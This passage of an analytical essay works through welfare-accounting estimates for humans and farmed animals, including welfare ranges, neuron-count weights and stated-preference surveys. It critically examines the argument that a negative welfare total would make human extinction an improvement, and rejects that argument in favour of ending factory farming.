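But this correction covers only people who have been born. DALYs have the same limitation, so over a long enough period they too make extinction look like an improvement. Painless extinction adds 332 billion lost years, the time that people now alive have left, and then prevents 2.8 billion DALYs every year. After about 119 years, the DALYs prevented exceed the years lost, and the world's health record looks better than if everyone had lived. The calculation is mistaken because it leaves out the good years that later generations would have had.

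### How poor people weigh life against income

If the neutral point is so uncertain, it seems sensible to ask poor people how they would trade years of life against money. Redfern, Li and colleagues explain in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* that many poorer countries have little or no evidence of this kind, and that analysts usually extrapolate from richer ones. GiveWell used to rely largely on its staff's moral judgements, so it commissioned IDinsight's survey in Ghana and Kenya.

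The interviewers estimated how much people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, and asked them to choose between a community programme that saved more lives and one that gave more families cash. IDinsight's *Beneficiary Profiles* (2019) reports that respondents put a higher value on preventing a death than most extrapolations from rich countries had predicted, and that they valued the lives of children under five above those of older people. Their answers implied that saving a young child was worth about as much as doubling 230 people's consumption for a year. GiveWell's staff had put the figure at 47, and the organisation later used 100. The survey led GiveWell to give more money to health charities, especially those that save young children.

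Many respondents chose to save the extra life however many families would otherwise get cash. In 2025 IDinsight tried again in Kenya and India, giving people more time to think and checking that they had understood the questions. *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that the Kenyan results were close to those of 2019. About a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would change their minds, and many cited a moral duty to save lives.

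We can learn from a refusal of that kind what people think is right, but not how much happiness a life contains. GiveWell has doubted that the 2019 answers represent people's true preferences. Even so, poor people's wish to keep their children alive is hard to reconcile with the idea that they consider lives like their own not worth living. A hedonist could reply that parents would want to save their children in any case. But she would need evidence about how poor people feel before overruling them, and there is little available.

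The ladder scores can also be used to make this comparison. In the 2019 survey, people with twice the consumption were 0.4 steps higher on the ladder. Suppose this difference is causal, so that doubling someone's consumption for a year adds 0.4 WELLBYs, and that a child whose life is saved will live for another 60 years at 2.8 on the ladder. Saving her is then worth 60 × (2.8 − *N*) WELLBYs, leaving aside her family's grief and any effect on the animals she will eat.

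| Neutral point | Value of saving the child (WELLBYs) | Equivalent number of people whose consumption doubles for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 134 | 336 |
| 1.26 | 92 | 231 |
| 2 | 48 | 120 |
| 2.82 | -1 | none |
| 5 | -132 | none |

The value of doubling an income is the same in every row, because the neutral point cancels out when we compare two levels of the same person's life. The neutral point does affect the value of preventing a death, because the alternative is no life at all. Raising the neutral point from 0.56 to 2 cuts the value of saving the child by nearly two thirds, and at 2.82 that value is zero. The second row's figure is very close to the 230 implied by people's stated choices, but only by coincidence, since it would be 154 if the child lived for only 40 more years.

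The last row implies that we should let the child die even if saving her cost nothing. Few people could believe that. The calculation also assumes that she stays at 2.8 for life. If she spent 20 years at 2.8 and then 40 years at 6, saving her would be worth -4 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 176 if it is 2.

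## How farmed animals are placed on the scale

Poor people's reports of how their lives are going can be hard to interpret, but farmed animals can't give any, so researchers have to infer the animals' welfare from their behaviour and living conditions. The welfare formula needs three figures for each species: how many are alive, how wide their welfare range is compared with a person's, and where in that range they spend their lives.

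### Animals alive and animals killed

The figures below come from several years around 2020, and all of them are approximate.

| Farmed animals | Alive at any one time | Killed each year | Alive ÷ killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 24 billion | 75 billion | 4 months |
| Pigs | 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 8 months |
| Cattle and buffaloes | 1.7 billion | 0.34 billion | 5 years |
| Fish | 100 billion | 124 billion | 10 months |
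| Shrimp | 230 billion | 440 billion | 6 months |

The two counts differ because animals live for different lengths of time, and dividing the number alive by the number killed each year gives a rough average lifespan. Farmed pigs and chickens usually die at weeks or months old (Blaxter, Åsbjer and Fraanje, 2024, *Animal welfare and ethics in food and agriculture*). Farms hold about 10 billion broilers at any moment but kill 69 billion a year, so about seven birds pass through each place in a shed every year. Cattle live for years, so many more are alive at any moment than die in a year. The egg industry also kills several billion male chicks a year, which adds a lot to the number killed but almost nothing to the number alive.

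Total welfare per year depends on how many animals are alive at any one time. Multiplying the 69 billion broilers killed by a yearly welfare figure would treat each bird as if it had lived a full year and overstate the total about sevenfold. The number killed is the right figure for suffering that happens once in each life, such as transport and slaughter.

Fish are harder to count because governments report them by weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divides the tonnage of each species by its typical weight at slaughter, and estimates that 124 billion fish were killed for food in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion. The average fish weighed a little under half a kilogram. The estimate leaves out fish that die while growing and those raised for other purposes. For shrimp, *Effects on microorganisms are much larger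 than those on animals and plants* (Grilo) uses an estimate by Rethink Priorities of 230 billion alive in 2020.

### Building a welfare range

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* covers eleven farmed species, though not cattle. It assumes hedonism, so a species' welfare range depends on how intense its pleasures and pains can be. Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain are for. An animal may use them to track what is good or bad for it, to compare options on a common measure, or to learn. On each theory, how intensely an animal can feel could be linked to how complex its perceptions, decisions and emotions are. Traits that indicate such complexity can then serve as proxies, or indirect evidence, for a wider range.

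Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, describes how the team turned these traits into numbers:

1. The researchers list the traits. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* has more than 90, including parental care and reversal learning, the ability to drop a habit that has stopped earning a reward and switch to another.
2. They search the scientific literature and judge whether each species likely has a trait, leans towards having it, leans towards lacking it or likely lacks it. If they find nothing, they mark it "unknown".
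3. A computer program converts each judgement into a probability. "Lean yes" means somewhere between 50% and 75%, for example, and "unknown" counts as zero. The program then decides at random, using that probability, whether the animal has the trait. It does this 10,000 times.
4. In each run, the program adds up the animal's traits and divides by the human total, on the assumption that humans have all of them. Traits that the researchers feel confident about count five times as much as the others.
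5. The program repeats the calculation under eight models, which use different traits or different formulas.
6. It adjusts for the speed of experience, which the researchers estimate from the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady to the animal. They give a 28% chance that this matters.
7. It multiplies the result by the probability that the species is sentient, or able to feel anything at all.
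8. It mixes the models by drawing from each of them equally often. The published figures include a ninth model, in which an animal's range is simply its number of neurons divided by a human's.

Suppose an animal's traits add up to 60% of the human total. One model divides the animal's total by the human total, which gives a range of 0.6. Another cubes both totals before dividing, so that each extra trait adds more than the one before, and gives 0.6³ = 0.216. If the animal is 90% likely to be sentient, and we leave out the adjustment for speed, these become 0.54 and 0.19. The choice of formula alone can therefore change the result nearly threefold.

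The probabilities of sentience start from estimates that three researchers made in 2019. The program raises them if an animal shows more of the relevant behaviours than humans perform unconsciously, and lowers them if it shows fewer. An exponent of ¼ keeps these changes small. Duffy admits that this exponent is somewhat arbitrary and that ½ or ⅙ would be just as defensible. The median probability is 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens and 0.33 for carp and salmon. The team had not studied shrimp for this purpose, so it borrowed the starting estimate for crabs.

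### The results and how to read them

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |

The low end of the chicken's interval comes entirely from the neuron model, which puts a chicken's range at about 0.002. Without that model, the interval starts at 0.086 and the median rises only slightly. The 0.002 therefore reflects the one-in-nine weight that the researchers gave to a quite different method, rather than a cautious reading of chickens' behaviour.

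The figures for fish combine uncertainty about whether fish feel anything with uncertainty about how wide their welfare range is if they do. The figure of 0.056 for salmon roughly represents a two-thirds chance that they feel nothing and a one-third chance that their range is about 0.17, so it does not necessarily mean that their feelings are very faint. A total utilitarian who wants to maximise expected welfare can treat those odds as equivalent to a certain range of 0.056, but someone who dislikes spending money that may bring no benefit will want to distinguish the two cases.

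For shrimp, the mean in Duffy's calculation is 0.19, more than six times the median of 0.029, because a few of the models give shrimp very wide ranges. For chickens, the mean and median are almost identical. Expected-value calculations require the mean, although most discussions quote the median.

Rethink Priorities is more willing to defend broad claims than precise figures. Assuming hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, it gives a 65% chance that the farmed vertebrates it studied have ranges within a factor of ten of the human range. It gives a 60% chance that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates'. The researchers find some results implausible, such as bees scoring higher than salmon, but they left the figures alone because they had no principled way to correct them.

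Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that the method treats traits as either present or absent when many come in degrees. Shrimp and bonobos are both social, but bonobos probably have much richer social lives. Brobin also suspects that a list of 5,000 narrow traits would widen the gap between species, since more intelligent animals probably have more of them. However, scientists know little about fish and flies, and counting every unknown trait as absent may understate their welfare ranges.

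Grilo identifies a more basic problem with one of the models, which counts 37 equally important traits connected with pleasure and pain. The model gives an animal that probably lacks a trait an average 12.5% chance of having it. A single such trait therefore guarantees a range of at least 0.125 ÷ 37 = 0.0034 if the animal is sentient, however simple it is. The same model gives bacteria a range of 0.074. Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, replied that he never intended the models for organisms so unlikely to be sentient. That is a fair answer about bacteria, but the same arithmetic keeps the ranges of shrimp and insects from falling very low.

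Replying to Brobin, Fischer called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He thinks they make sense only alongside a general argument that, if hedonism is true, animals' capacity for pain probably isn't very different from ours. The researchers put the burden of proof on anyone who claims a difference. This choice affects the results at least as much as the data do. People who start by thinking a chicken's feelings are far less intense than a person's will find little in the list of traits to change their minds, because the list doesn't measure intensity.

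### The book and later revisions

The project became a book in 2024. Fischer says in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method stayed the same, though the team explained it better and said more about its limits. The estimates changed, and the book's means are 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp and 0.27 for shrimp.

The mean for shrimp rose by less than half, from Duffy's earlier 0.19 to 0.27 in the book. The rise looks almost ninefold, from 0.031 to 0.27, if the old median is compared with the new mean. But the book's medians are close to its means, so anyone who had been using the old median now has a much larger number.

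Brobin says the project mixes three models: one that counts traits, one that uses several measurements of the brain, and an "equality model" that gives every species the same range. Rethink Priorities had left the equality model out of its online estimates because critics could accuse it of biasing them in favour of animals. Including the equality model raises the smallest ranges most, which may explain why carp and shrimp rose more than chickens while pigs fell.

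Fischer told Grilo that Rethink Priorities now endorses only what it published in the book, and that people should pay attention to the order of magnitude. Fischer also calls the results "tentative" on the book's companion page, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* asks whether it is time to add to this work, since almost every post about animal welfare on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes the project's figures. The book's estimate for chickens is only a fifth higher than the online one, so the calculations here keep the online figure of 0.332.

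### A range is not the worth of a life

The figure of 0.332 compares how intensely a chicken and a human can feel at a single moment, so Rethink Priorities rejects the reading that three chickens are worth one person. The welfare a whole life can hold also depends on how long it lasts. A broiler that farmers kill at about seven and a half weeks (0.145 years) can have at most as much welfare as a human would have in 0.332 × 0.145, or about 0.05, years at the top of the human range. A person who lives for 80 years can have about 1,700 times as much.

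A welfare range measures how far an animal's welfare can rise or fall, not how much the animal suffers. A hen who spent every moment at the top of her range would add 0.332 to the world's welfare each year, and a hen at the bottom would subtract the same amount. To know whether a hen's life is good or bad, we also need her welfare level.

Here Rethink Priorities puts the neutral point in the middle of the human range. Its figure for moving a hen from a cage to an aviary is therefore 0.025 DALYs a year, which matches the formula.

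### Are broilers' lives bad?

Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start new charities, has scored the living conditions of many kinds of animal on a scale from -100 to 100. Chickens on factory farms score -56, which converts to a welfare level of -0.56. The agricultural economists Norwood and Lusk judge these lives more favourably, pointing to broilers' plentiful food and low death rate. Norwood rated them 3 out of 10, which converts to 0.3, while Sara Shields rated them -8, which converts to -0.8.

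| Who estimated the level | Welfare level of a broiler | Full-welfare years per bird per year | Broilers that cancel out one person at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shields | -0.8 | -0.27 | 2.3 |
| Charity Entrepreneurship | -0.56 | -0.19 | 3.2 |
| Norwood | 0.3 | +0.10 | none |

If Norwood is right, broiler farming adds welfare to the world while the birds are alive, and a total utilitarian should count it as a benefit. But the evidence he and Lusk cite is weaker than it looks. The death rate of about 5% covers only seven or eight weeks. If birds kept dying at that rate, about 30% would be dead within a year. Food and water prevent hunger and thirst, but they are little evidence of how a bird feels for the rest of the day.

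The Welfare Footprint Project (now the Welfare Footprint Institute) tries to replace such overall scores with a record of what happens to the animals. Its researchers list the harms that a typical animal experiences and estimate how long each one lasts and how intense it is. They sort pain into four intensities: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. According to the project's *Frequently asked questions*, these categories depend mostly on how far the pain disrupts what the animal is doing. The project's *Quantifying pain in laying hens* has chapters on broken keel bones, pecking wounds, egg peritonitis (a painful infection of the abdomen), the frustration of hens who can't behave as they are motivated to, and the capture and transport of hens on their last day. The researchers have applied the same method to broilers.

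This produces a number of hours at each intensity, and hours are easier to check than a score of -56. A vet can dispute how many hens break a bone or how long the bone takes to heal. But to turn the hours into a welfare level, we must also decide how much worse one intensity is than another.

In an invented example, a hen spends 2,000 hours of a year in hurtful pain, 200 hours in disabling pain and one minute in excruciating pain, and feels neutral the rest of the time. If disabling pain is ten times as bad as hurtful pain, and excruciating pain is a hundred times as bad, her year contains the equivalent of about 4,000 hours of hurtful pain, and the minute adds less than two of those hours. If excruciating pain is instead 100,000 times as bad as hurtful pain, the total is about 5,670 hours, and the minute accounts for almost 30% of it.

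Such steep weights don't fit well on a scale from -1 to 1. If excruciating pain is set at -1, hurtful pain is at -0.00001, and the hen's average level for the year is practically zero. If hurtful pain is set at -1 instead, so that an hour of it cancels out an hour of full welfare, her average is about -0.65, but excruciating pain is at -100,000, far below the bottom of the scale. The same hours of pain can therefore put her life near neutral or make it miserable, depending on which pain is set at -1.

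The difficulty comes from placing the neutral point in the middle of the range. The top of the scale is ordinary good health, so an hour of the worst agony can be no worse than an hour of ordinary health is good. Few people who have been in agony would accept another hour of it in exchange for an extra hour of ordinary health. If the worst pains are much worse than the scale allows, it understates the suffering of the animals and people who experience them.

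Hours of pain also leave out anything the animals enjoy. Alonso and Schuck-Paim say in *Beyond Suffering* that the Welfare Footprint Project has concentrated on negative experiences so far, and they propose a similar way to record pleasure. The project doesn't assume that pain and pleasure belong on one simple scale, so even a complete record of both would not give a single welfare level without further judgements. Its totals can also count the same hour twice, because the researchers have so far added together pains that an animal feels at the same time, although the animal may be able to attend to only one of them at any moment (Welfare Footprint Project, *Simultaneous affective experiences and potential for positive welfare*).

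We have less evidence about fish and shrimp. Mood and colleagues report that most farmed fish die by suffocating in air or in a slurry of ice and water, usually without stunning, and that at least 70% have no legal protection at slaughter. These deaths are probably very unpleasant, but they take up a tiny part of a life that lasts for months. Estimating a carp's average welfare would require knowing how it feels in its pond on an ordinary day, and scientists know little about what most farmed fish need.

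### Weighting animals by their neurons

The main alternative to scoring traits is to count neurons. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed weighting animals' interests by how many neurons they have. Reason's *Counting Neurons and the Moral Standing of People vs. Animals* gives his approximate figures as 50,000 for a beetle, 200 million for a chicken and 80 billion for a human.

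A more general version raises the ratio to a power:

weight = (animal's neurons ÷ human's neurons)ᵏ

An animal's weight is proportional to its number of neurons when the exponent *k* is 1, and every animal with neurons has the same weight as a person when *k* is 0. *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations* uses exponents of 0.19 and 0.5. The table applies these exponents to the neuron counts in Grilo's post: 86 billion for humans, 430 million for pigs, 220 million for chickens, 13 million for salmon and 80,000 for shrimp.

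| Species | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.37 |
| Chickens | 0.0026 | 0.051 | 0.32 |
| Salmon | 0.00015 | 0.012 | 0.19 |
| Shrimp | 0.0000009 | 0.001 | 0.07 |

With an exponent of 1, it takes about 390 chickens or more than a million shrimp to match one person, compared with about three chickens or 14 shrimp with an exponent of 0.19. A smaller exponent increases the weight given to small-brained animals most. Moving from 1 to 0.5 multiplies a chicken's weight by about 20 and a shrimp's by about 1,000.

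According to Reason, MacAskill intends the neuron count as a rough measure of differences in animals' capacity for wellbeing. What We Owe the Future's *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), an essay that partly shaped the book's discussion of animals, argues that intelligence may be a reasonable guide to how much moral concern an animal deserves, and that experts consider the number of neurons the best available proxy for intelligence. For a hedonist, this argument isn't enough, because an animal could be clever without feeling pain intensely. A better argument is that feelings presumably require certain brain structures, and an animal with very little of them may not be capable of much feeling. Counting neurons also requires less judgement than deciding whether a salmon "leans" towards having a trait, and it avoids the odd result that a simple organism gains substantial weight by having one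 trait out of 37.

Critics reply that most neurons may have nothing to do with feeling. Brobin notes that many may serve only cognitive tasks such as arithmetic, and that neurons differ in size, firing speed and number of connections. Two animals with the same number of neurons could therefore feel very differently. If pain exists to make an animal protect an injury, a hen's pain needs to be as compelling as a person's, and it isn't obvious why that should require the 86 billion neurons of a human brain.

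Neuron counts also don't determine which exponent to use. Grilo reports that an exponent of about 0.19, found by fitting a curve to the book's welfare ranges, explains 79% of their variation, but this fit is not independent evidence that either the exponent or the ranges are right. He prefers the geometric mean of an animal's share of human neurons and the welfare range that Rethink Priorities published online. This gives 0.029 for chickens and 0.00017 for shrimp, both much lower than the online figures.

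Some philosophers think the exponent should in effect be zero. Višak argues in *Capacity for Welfare across Species* that members of different species have the same capacity for welfare even though their mental abilities differ. On that view, a hen at -0.5 is as badly off as a person at -0.5, and the welfare of two such hens cancels out that of one person at the top of the human range.

More research on behaviour may not settle this. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* explains that the same measurements are compatible with different conclusions. If a hen and a pig show equally strong signs of distress, they may feel equally bad, or the hen may feel less and show it more readily. We can't tell which is true from the measurements unless we already assume something about how similar the two species are.

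### What the Belgian public thinks

People who don't care unusually strongly about animals might reject figures like these. Bruers, an economist at KU Leuven in Belgium, therefore surveyed Dutch-speaking Belgian adults online in May 2024. He kept the answers of 112 people who passed an attention check. They compared the worst suffering a human could experience in an hour with the worst that a dog, bird, fish, shrimp or fly could.

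The median respondent said that birds' worst suffering is about as intense as humans', which would correspond to a range of 1. The geometric mean for birds was 0.46, still higher than Rethink Priorities' 0.332, and for shrimp it was 0.14. To calculate these means, Bruers had to exclude anyone who said that an animal cannot suffer or that human suffering is infinitely more intense, so the means overstate the average view. He asked about "birds" rather than chickens because people who eat chicken may be reluctant to attribute feelings to them. This may have removed that bias, but respondents who pictured a parrot or a crow may view broilers differently.

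Participants then rated welfare from -10 to 10. Weighted by how confident people felt, the average was -2.9 for a broiler on a typical Flemish farm and 0.6 for a wild chick that dies young, though the chick's score was not reliably different from zero. Participants rated their own well-being over the past month at 2.6 on average. Dividing these ratings by 10 puts them on the scale used here. The broiler's level is then -0.29, about half as bad as Charity Entrepreneurship's estimate, and with a welfare range of 0.332, about six broilers would cancel out one person at 0.6. The participants' own level is 0.26, so if other people feel much as they do, human lives contain much less welfare than the 0.6 assumed in the calculations here.

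Bruers concludes that most people think a broiler suffers about as much as a human is happy. But he asked them only about the worst suffering each animal can feel, not whether a chicken's greatest happiness matches a person's. People also rated each species against its own best and worst states, so -3 for a chicken and 3 for a person may not be equally far from neutral. One reader of the survey suggested that many respondents may believe only that torturing a bird would hurt it terribly and that life on a broiler farm is fairly uncomfortable.

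The sample was small, and it matched the population only in age and gender. Those invited could see before opening the survey that it was about animal welfare, which may have attracted people who care about animals. However, the half of participants who said they were not involved in animal welfare rated broilers' lives lower than the others did, at -3.2 compared with -1.1.

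## Adding the three together, and what the sum implies

The same formula works for people and farmed animals, so we can add their welfare together. The researcher Kyle Fish did this in 2023 for every year from 1961 to 2021. He tentatively concluded that the combined total may be below zero and falling. Poverty is already part of this total, because it lowers average human welfare.

### The total for 2021

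Fish based his animal counts on data from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency. He used Rethink Priorities' online median ranges. For species without one, he used another species' range, giving cattle, sheep, goats and ducks the chicken's 0.332 and most farmed fish the salmon's 0.056. He took the animals' levels mainly from Charity Entrepreneurship's scores and held them constant over the sixty years, but let the human level rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

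The table applies his ranges and levels to published counts of animals alive at one time. Faunalytics' *How Many Shrimps Are Killed For Food?* gives the numbers of chickens, farmed fish and shrimp, and Reason gives MacAskill's figures for pigs, cattle and sheep.

| Group | Alive (billions) | Welfare range | Welfare level | Full-welfare years per year (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.9 | 1 | 0.6 | +4.74 |
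| Chickens | 33.1 | 0.332 | -0.5 | -5.49 |
| Shrimp | 230 | 0.031 | -0.4 | -2.85 |
| Farmed fish | 102.8 | 0.056 | -0.44 | -2.53 |
| Pigs | 1 | 0.515 | -0.4 | -0.21 |
| Cattle | 1.5 | 0.332 | -0.2 | -0.10 |
| Sheep | 1 | 0.332 | -0.2 | -0.07 |
| Total | | | | -6.51 |

Farmed animals subtract 11.25 billion full-welfare years annually, and people add 4.74 billion. Goats and ducks would lower the total slightly.

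In 1961 there were about 3.1 billion people. At a welfare level of 0.4 each, they added 1.24 billion to the total. Chickens outnumbered people by less than a billion, so they subtracted at most 0.68 billion. According to Fish, the total stayed positive for about twenty years and then fell. Between 1961 and 2021, the human contribution nearly quadrupled, while the chickens' suffering grew at least eightfold.

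### What would change the sign

The total for 2021 would be zero if the animals' part were 2.4 times smaller. That is a small margin for numbers this uncertain.

Even the number of chickens is uncertain. The Humane League's *How many chickens are in the world?* cites FAO data for a population of over 33 billion in 2020, while Bitchin' Chickens' *Awareness Campaigns* (2025) cites the same agency for 25.8 billion in 2021. Using the lower count raises the total to -5.3 billion. Leaving out shrimp raises it further to about -2.5 billion, and leaving out farmed fish as well brings it just above zero. With the lower count, the welfare totals for humanity and farmed land animals nearly cancel out, and the overall total is negative only because of fish and shrimp, whose experiences we understand least.

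The total also depends on the welfare levels assumed. If the roughly 10 billion broilers alive at any time have Norwood's welfare level of 0.3 instead of -0.5, the original total rises to -3.9 billion. If people everywhere are only as happy as Bruers's Belgian participants, at 0.26, it falls to -9.2 billion.

The ranges allow even larger changes. Chickens contribute anywhere from -0.03 billion to -14.4 billion across Rethink Priorities' interval for them. Replacing the online medians with the book's means, and using the carp's mean for all farmed fish, lowers the total to about -38 billion. Shrimp then account for well over half of the animals' suffering.

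Fish's assumption that people became happier is also debatable, since some researchers doubt that average happiness has risen much with economic growth. The dispute doesn't affect the total for 2021, but if people were already at 0.6 in 1961, the total has fallen further than he estimated.

### Kaufman's objection

In *Weighing Animal Worth* (2023), the blogger Jeff Kaufman reran the calculation with lower weights for animals. Dividing the weights by three made total welfare roughly flat over the sixty years, and dividing them by ten made it rise. In the table, the same changes turn the total for 2021 into +1.0 billion and +3.6 billion, respectively. Rethink Priorities itself says that giving up hedonism alone could change the weights by that much.

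Kaufman also suspected that the published weights were too high. He argued that people rarely study the moral weight of animals unless they already care a lot about animals, and that junior researchers work among colleagues who feel the same way. He predicted that a team chosen without regard to how much its members cared about animals would reach results far less favorable to animals.

Several people at Rethink Priorities disagreed in the comments on *Weighing Animal Worth*. Fischer said he had written a book criticising arguments for veganism and had defended views on which different moral rules apply to humans and animals. He still found it hard to get very low weights for animals if hedonism is true. He thought that much lower weights would have to be based on something other than welfare, such as rights or a special loyalty to humans.

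The organisation's co-chief executive, who had minimal involvement in the research, said it had moved him from valuing a year of human life at about 300 chicken years to about three, assuming chickens are sentient. Kaufman replied that even 300 might be unusually favourable to chickens, though he became less sure after seeing two small surveys with median answers of about 500 and 1,000. The surveys didn't make clear whether people were comparing moments or whole lives. At 300 chickens to one person, the world's chickens would subtract only about 0.06 billion full-welfare years. The total would still be about −1.1 billion because of fish and shrimp, but it would be about +4.6 billion if every animal's weight fell in the same proportion as the chicken's.

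Other commenters pointed out that nobody approaches the question without bias. Most people eat animals and have an interest in thinking it does little harm. One argued that popular opinion is a poor standard, since donors don't value the lives of the global poor according to how much the typical American cares about them.

A later critique, *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, suggested that the team should have included researchers sceptical of animal welfare. It quoted Fischer's admission that he is "not above motivated reasoning". In the discussion of the critique, Fischer argued that even a 20% credence that animals have no welfare range wouldn't cut the estimates tenfold. He is right, since it would cut them by only a fifth. But Kaufman needs less than a tenfold cut, because the total in the table reaches zero when that credence is about 58%.

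The charge of bias is a reason to expect the true weights to be somewhat lower, but we can't work out from it how much lower. Emily Oehlsen, who led global health and wellbeing grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that comparisons between people and chickens could easily be off by a factor of ten. A much smaller error would be enough to change the sign of Fish's total.

### Counting neurons

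MacAskill's method, which weights by neuron count, gives a very different answer. On this weighting, humans outweigh all farmed animals, including farmed fish, by about thirty to one. If the animals' average welfare is -0.4, they subtract roughly 0.1 billion full-welfare years a year, leaving a total of about +4.6 billion.

MacAskill noted that the total would still be negative if chickens and fish suffered at least forty times as intensely as the average person is happy. The scale used here rules that out, because with people at 0.6, an animal at -1, the lowest score, is only 1.7 times as far from neutral, relative to its own range. A factor of forty would require the worst pains to lie far below the bottom of the scale, as the steep weights for excruciating pain imply.

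Grilo calculates that human welfare outweighs the suffering of farmed animals when the exponent on neuron counts is at least about 0.61. The numbers and levels in the table give a lower break-even exponent, about 0.36. Grilo's is presumably higher because he takes the animals' lives to be worse compared with ours. His preferred exponent of 0.5 lies between the two thresholds, so the total is negative with his estimates of how animals fare and positive with Fish's.

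### From a negative total to extinction

If the total is negative and extinction would bring it to zero, extinction looks like an improvement. The philosopher Todd May came close to saying so in a 2018 New York Times essay, reprinted by Gulf News as *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*. He wrote that extinction would be a tragedy but "might just be a good thing", because of the suffering people cause animals through factory farming, climate change and habitat destruction.

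May set this suffering against human art, science and reason. He asked how many people we should be willing to sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works, and answered that even one is too many. If art can't justify one human death, he reasoned, it can't justify the torment of vast numbers of animals, unless there is a profound moral gap between them and us. But this comparison leaves out happiness, which is most of what a hedonist would count on the human side. May does include happiness in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, a summary of his later book, and says that for most people it outweighs unhappiness.

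*Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* doesn't endorse killing anyone. May argues that asking living people to end their lives would cause great suffering to those with much to lose, whereas people who are never born lose nothing. Painless extinction would remove the suffering but not the loss, so his argument better suits a world where everyone stops having children. But if each year of human survival adds 6.5 billion units to the deficit, a total utilitarian must prefer a faster extinction.

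Fish rejects the inference. When Kaufman first summarised the estimate as showing that human extinction would be a very good thing, Fish called this "a grave misconstrual". Kaufman reworded the sentence several times and eventually removed any mention of extinction. Fish is more worried that present practices will become permanent, and that people will treat any future digital minds as they have treated animals. Both worries are reasons to change what humanity does.

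To get from the table to the conclusion that we should welcome extinction, we need all of the following premises:

- The total for people and farmed animals really is negative.
- If humanity survives, farming will continue at a similar scale and in similar conditions.
- Farming ends when people die out, and the way the animals die doesn't cancel the gain.
- Effects on wild animals don't reverse the result.
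- There is no way to end farming and keep humanity.

We can fairly safely assume that farming would end if humans went extinct. Chickens left in locked sheds would die of thirst, but on this scale three days at -1 are only as bad as six ordinary days at -0.5. Dying of thirst would count for much more if extreme pain falls far below -1, but so would the worst moments in ordinary farming.

The weakest claim is that we can't end animal farming without ending humanity. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) replied to May that nothing forces us to have factory farms, and cited Jacy Reese's *The End of Animal Farming*, which argues that people could stop slaughtering animals within a few hundred years. May's position seems to have shifted. In Literary Hub he suggested that humanity might face a "moral hanging", his term for knowing you have done something terrible that you can't undo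 and will keep doing for the rest of your life. Yet in the summary of his book he says that cutting back factory farming is difficult but not impossible. If humanity continued without farmed animals, the total would be +4.74 billion a year, better than both extinction and the present.

But being able to end factory farming doesn't mean we will. Suppose it lasts another 200 years at its present scale and then stops. The accumulated deficit would be about 1,300 billion full-welfare years, and people would need another 275 years to make up for it, so the total from survival would become positive after about 475 years. Suppose instead that we don't know whether farming will stop after 200 years or continue as long as humanity does. Over a thousand years, survival has a positive expected value only if the chance that farming stops is above 72%. Over much longer periods, that threshold falls towards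 a limit of about 58%.

These thresholds assume that Fish's weights are right, human numbers and happiness stay the same, and wild animals don't matter. On those assumptions, the mere possibility of reform doesn't make survival the better bet. A total utilitarian who thought factory farming would probably last forever would have to expect extinction to be an improvement, but would still think it best for humanity to survive and end factory farming. The numbers since 1961 aren't reassuring, and May expects meat consumption to keep rising in countries such as India and China. However, sixty years of data are weak evidence about the next thousand years, particularly if advanced AI changes how people produce food.

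### Wild animals

Fish's estimate leaves out wild animals, partly because data is scarce, and he said including them could change the sign of his conclusions. In an earlier calculation, Grilo used figures of about 620 trillion wild fish, 10¹⁸ insects and other land arthropods, and 10²¹ nematodes, which are tiny worms. Even a small effect on animals this numerous would outweigh everything in the table.

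Suppose that human extinction increased the number of wild fish by a tenth and that each fish has the salmon's welfare range of 0.056. The extra fish would cancel the whole 6.5 billion gained by ending humanity and farming if their average welfare level were -0.002, and would double the gain if it were +0.002. Nobody can measure the average welfare of wild fish that precisely.

Weighting welfare by neuron count reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because wild fish have about 17 times as many neurons in total as people. With that weighting, a 10% increase in the number of wild fish would offset all the lost human happiness if the additional fish had a welfare level of about +0.35.

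Human extinction would probably increase the number of wild animals in the near term, but it might reduce the total over all time. Mogensen cites estimates that the numbers of land and marine vertebrates have fallen by averages of 28% and 22% over about forty years. In roughly a billion years, however, the brightening Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, and only a technologically advanced civilisation could save the biosphere. The collapse of ecosystems could also shrink the human population, so fewer wild animals wouldn't always mean more people.

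Whether more wild animals would be good depends on whether their lives are good. Many species produce far more offspring than can survive, so most die young. Some writers conclude that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, but Mogensen calls the arguments far from conclusive. MacAskill is also unsure whether wild animals have positive wellbeing. Mogensen quotes the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott's conjecture that farmed and laboratory animals suffer no more than wild animals do from hunger, cold, disease and predators. If Callicott is right and wild animals' lives are bad, replacing farms with wilderness might achieve much less than May hopes.

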